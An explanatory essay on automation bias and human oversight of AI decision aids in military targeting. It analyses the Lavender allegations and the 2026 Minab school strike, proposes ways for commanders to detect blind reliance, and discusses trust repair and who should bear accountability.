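The recorded data support the second reading more strongly, since a crew that had deferred to Aegis would have seen a climbing airliner. Telling that crew to trust the machine less would not have helped Flight 655. Singer's point still holds in a narrower form, because once someone had identified the aircraft as an F-14, the label made one person's mistake look like the system's finding, and others stopped questioning it. The displays also made the mistake hard to catch. The large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so an officer had to compare successive numbers on a small readout. Fogarty recommended changing this.

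### Lavender: the allegations and the denial

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into an AI system called Lavender. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him the army had used it in Gaza to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army approved its widespread use after a check of several hundred names found it about 90 percent accurate. According to the officers, personnel then often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

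The Israeli army denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and that analysts must examine each target independently.

The Washington Post reported in December 2024, again largely from anonymous sources, that Lavender did produce predictions and that officers had argued internally about the quality of AI-derived intelligence. Two of its sources said that before the war the army required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a prediction, and that it reduced this to one when the war began. This supports part of Abraham's account. Neither investigation has produced records that would let outsiders measure how often analysts rejected a name or how often the system was wrong.

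If the officers' figures are right, the list would have contained about 3,700 people whom the system had marked wrongly, and 20 seconds spent confirming a person's sex could have caught only the women among them. The procedure would then have required blind reliance, because it left out the evidence that could have changed the answer. If the army's description is right, there was an independent examination between consulting the database and each strike, and the question is how good that examination was. Approval logs could show which account is right, but the army has not released any.

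### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, has recorded at least 157 people killed, including 123 children. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of the evidence about the cause comes from anonymous officials.

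The accounts agree most closely about the old intelligence. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, which still labelled the building military. By 2016, a fence separated the school from the base, and satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. One analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but the analyst's remarks went into a system with no connection to the main targeting database, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

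No published evidence shows that AI nominated the school as a target. In March, officials told the New York Times that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology. By September, officials involved in the inquiry listed over-reliance on AI among the causes. They told Bloomberg that the site, already misclassified, went into the Maven Smart System with other potential targets and emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Their account places Maven between the database and the target list, but it doesn't establish whether an algorithm ranked the school or officers chose it using the software, or whether people drawing up a list by hand would have left it off. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

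According to the officials, some Central Command staff thought Maven would flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials are right, these staff took the absence of an alert as a sign that the record was sound, an error of omission like the one on the *Royal Majesty*. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, which has reportedly caught some anomalies. Staff now have reason to expect warnings, so they also need to know how many stale records the function misses.

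In July, CNN reported a different failure. According to the summary in Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, the targeting databases contained warnings that some records were out of date, but senior commanders approved strikes anyway, for what two sources called "expediency". Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, writes that analysts had reportedly updated the records for mobile and more threatening sites first and left fixed sites until later.

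Overriding a warning is the opposite of trusting a system too much. Both accounts could be true, because commanders may have overridden warnings from one system while staff later in the process trusted another to catch any remaining problems. The remedies differ. Better training in automation bias might help someone who assumes that no warning means no problem, but it won't stop a commander who has read the warning and is in a hurry. More than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours, and work on target lists that had once taken hours took minutes.

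Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm, whose members might have assessed the school differently, had also shrunk from ten people to one. No one on the team reviewed the site, though officials are not sure that a review would have raised concerns.

The military may still not have done its usual review of the intelligence behind the strike. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported that leaders had not yet ordered one. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Hegseth's advisers intend to hold back the findings until after the November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon says the investigation continues.

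### Signs a commander can measure

Blind reliance should be detected before it causes a disaster. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, propose monitoring both an AI system and the people who work with it, much as air forces continually evaluate aircrew. They don't specify what to measure, but a headquarters already has most of the data needed in its logs.

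One sign of blind reliance is that overrides fall towards zero while errors continue. Suppose random checks keep finding that about 20 in every 1,000 of a planning agent's outputs are wrong. Officers override 18 outputs per 1,000 in March, nine in May and two in July. Even if every override was correct, the share of errors they catch has dropped from 90 to 10 percent. The same fall in overrides might be good news if the random checks had also found fewer errors. A good response is to show officers the errors they let through, and to have them answer a sample of cases before they see the agent's output. Demanding more overrides is the wrong response, because officers can meet a quota by rejecting good plans.

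Short approval times can show that officers did not read the output. Adults read about 240 words a minute, so a 300-word recommendation takes roughly 75 seconds. If the typical approval takes 10 seconds, the officer has read the headline at most. Long approval times are weak evidence of careful checking, since people who inspected circuit boards after the robot spent as long on them as those who worked alone, yet found fewer defects. Disabling the approve button for a minute would only make people wait. A commander would do better to reduce the number of outputs each officer must approve, so that officers have time to consult an independent source.

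Missed planted errors are the most direct evidence of blind reliance, because the unit knows the right answer. An analyst who catches 12 of 20 has a true catch rate between about 36 and 81 percent, so one session can identify a serious problem but not rank analysts. The supervisor should then give the analyst similar cases without the agent's labels. If the analyst misses them again, the cause is a lack of skill or poor imagery, and a lecture on automation bias won't help. If the analyst gets them right, the agent's labels are causing the misses. Until the results improve, the unit should stop counting that analyst's approval as a check on that kind of output.

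Planting errors carries risks. A false label that reaches the real operational picture could send a patrol to the wrong place or lead to a strike. Analysts may dismiss a real launcher as another test, come to resent the supervisor, or learn to recognise planted cases by some quirk of the images. Frequent planting also makes errors more common, so the test will overstate people's ordinary vigilance. Airport security software has for years inserted pictures of weapons into X-ray images and told the screener straight afterwards. A military unit should likewise reveal each planted error before the output can leave the analyst's desk, and should plant none in a system that can release a weapon. With those limits, planting errors can improve vigilance as well as test it. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find rare ones afterwards.

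People sometimes can't say why they accepted an output. To check for this, a supervisor can pick five accepted outputs a week and ask what evidence, other than the agent's answer, supported each. But people's memory of that evidence is unreliable. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, and about two-thirds of them later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. Officers should therefore write down one line of evidence when they approve an output. If they have none, the output should go back for an independent check. Someone also has to compare a few of these lines with the sources, because officers will start writing a stock phrase if nobody reads them.

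### Rejecting an agent after one visible error

An analyst who sees the agent label a combine harvester "military" with 99 percent confidence may start ignoring all its labels. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) measured this reaction by asking people to forecast students' success from their applications, with money at stake. About two-thirds of those who had not seen a statistical model's forecasts chose to rely on the model. Only about a quarter of those who had seen its forecasts, including its errors, chose to do so, although the model was more accurate than they were.

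One more error is usually weak evidence. If an agent has made six mistakes in 300 tested cases and then makes another, its observed error rate rises from 2 to about 2.3 percent. A single mistake matters much more when it reveals a new kind of failure. After the first error on a harvester, a unit should test the agent on 50 other pieces of farm machinery and, in the meantime, distrust it only on farm machinery.

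Researchers have tried several ways of restoring trust. Esther Kox and colleagues (2021) ran a simulated military mission in which an AI teammate failed to warn participants of an approaching enemy. Trust recovered significantly only when the agent expressed regret, and recovered most when it also explained the failure. Such repairs become less effective when failures are repeated. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert (2023) had 400 people work with a virtual robot that made three mistakes, and tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises. None fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness.

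Restoring trust in an agent is a success only if the agent deserves it. An apology doesn't make software more accurate, and explanations can also restore trust that isn't deserved. In a 2003 study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, students used an automated aid to look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs. After seeing an aid make mistakes, the students distrusted even a reliable one. Learning why it might err restored their trust and reliance, even when the aid didn't merit them.

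Fixing the agent and demonstrating the fix changes the agent as well as people's attitude towards it, but fewer experiments have tested this approach. The closest evidence is from John Lee and Neville Moray (1992), whose participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Their trust fell when a pump developed a fault and recovered gradually as they kept working with it. For the harvester, the developer could retrain the agent and test it on 60 new pictures of harvesters while the analysts watch. If it makes no mistakes, its error rate on harvesters is probably below 5 percent. The unit would still have to rerun its other tests, as it would after any update.

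Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later found that people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A planning agent might let an officer shift the departure time or choose between two routes. That should make the officer less likely to reject the plan outright, but a person who has adjusted a plan may also be more confident in it than the evidence justifies.

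### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people who supervise automated systems can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. Her term reverses the purpose of a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both stressed operators' mistakes, although confusing displays and automation had shaped what the operators knew.

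An officer who has ten seconds to approve each strike recommendation is in that position, because the signature gives an inquiry someone to name.

The usual argument is that a human must remain accountable, because software can't be punished, feel shame or answer to the bereaved. If officers could pass responsibility to the agent, they would have less reason to check it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found experimentally in 2000 that people who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both omission and commission. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles likewise hold personnel responsible for the development and use of AI.

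Elish's argument is compatible with holding people accountable, provided they are the right people. Accountability improves a decision only when the person making it has time to judge, evidence from outside the agent and the authority to refuse. Where an officer lacked these, the responsibility belongs with whoever set the pace, cut the reviewers, approved the test report or bought a display that hid the altitude. Military inquiries have sometimes made the opposite mistake and held nobody accountable, as when the Navy disciplined no one for Flight 655.

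A unit can put some safeguards against blind reliance in place before anything goes wrong. It can record who approved each decision, how long they had, what independent source they consulted, and who set the number of approvals expected that day. A written order should protect officers who refuse an output for lack of evidence. If the log contains no use of that order in six months, that is another possible sign of blind reliance for the commander to investigate.
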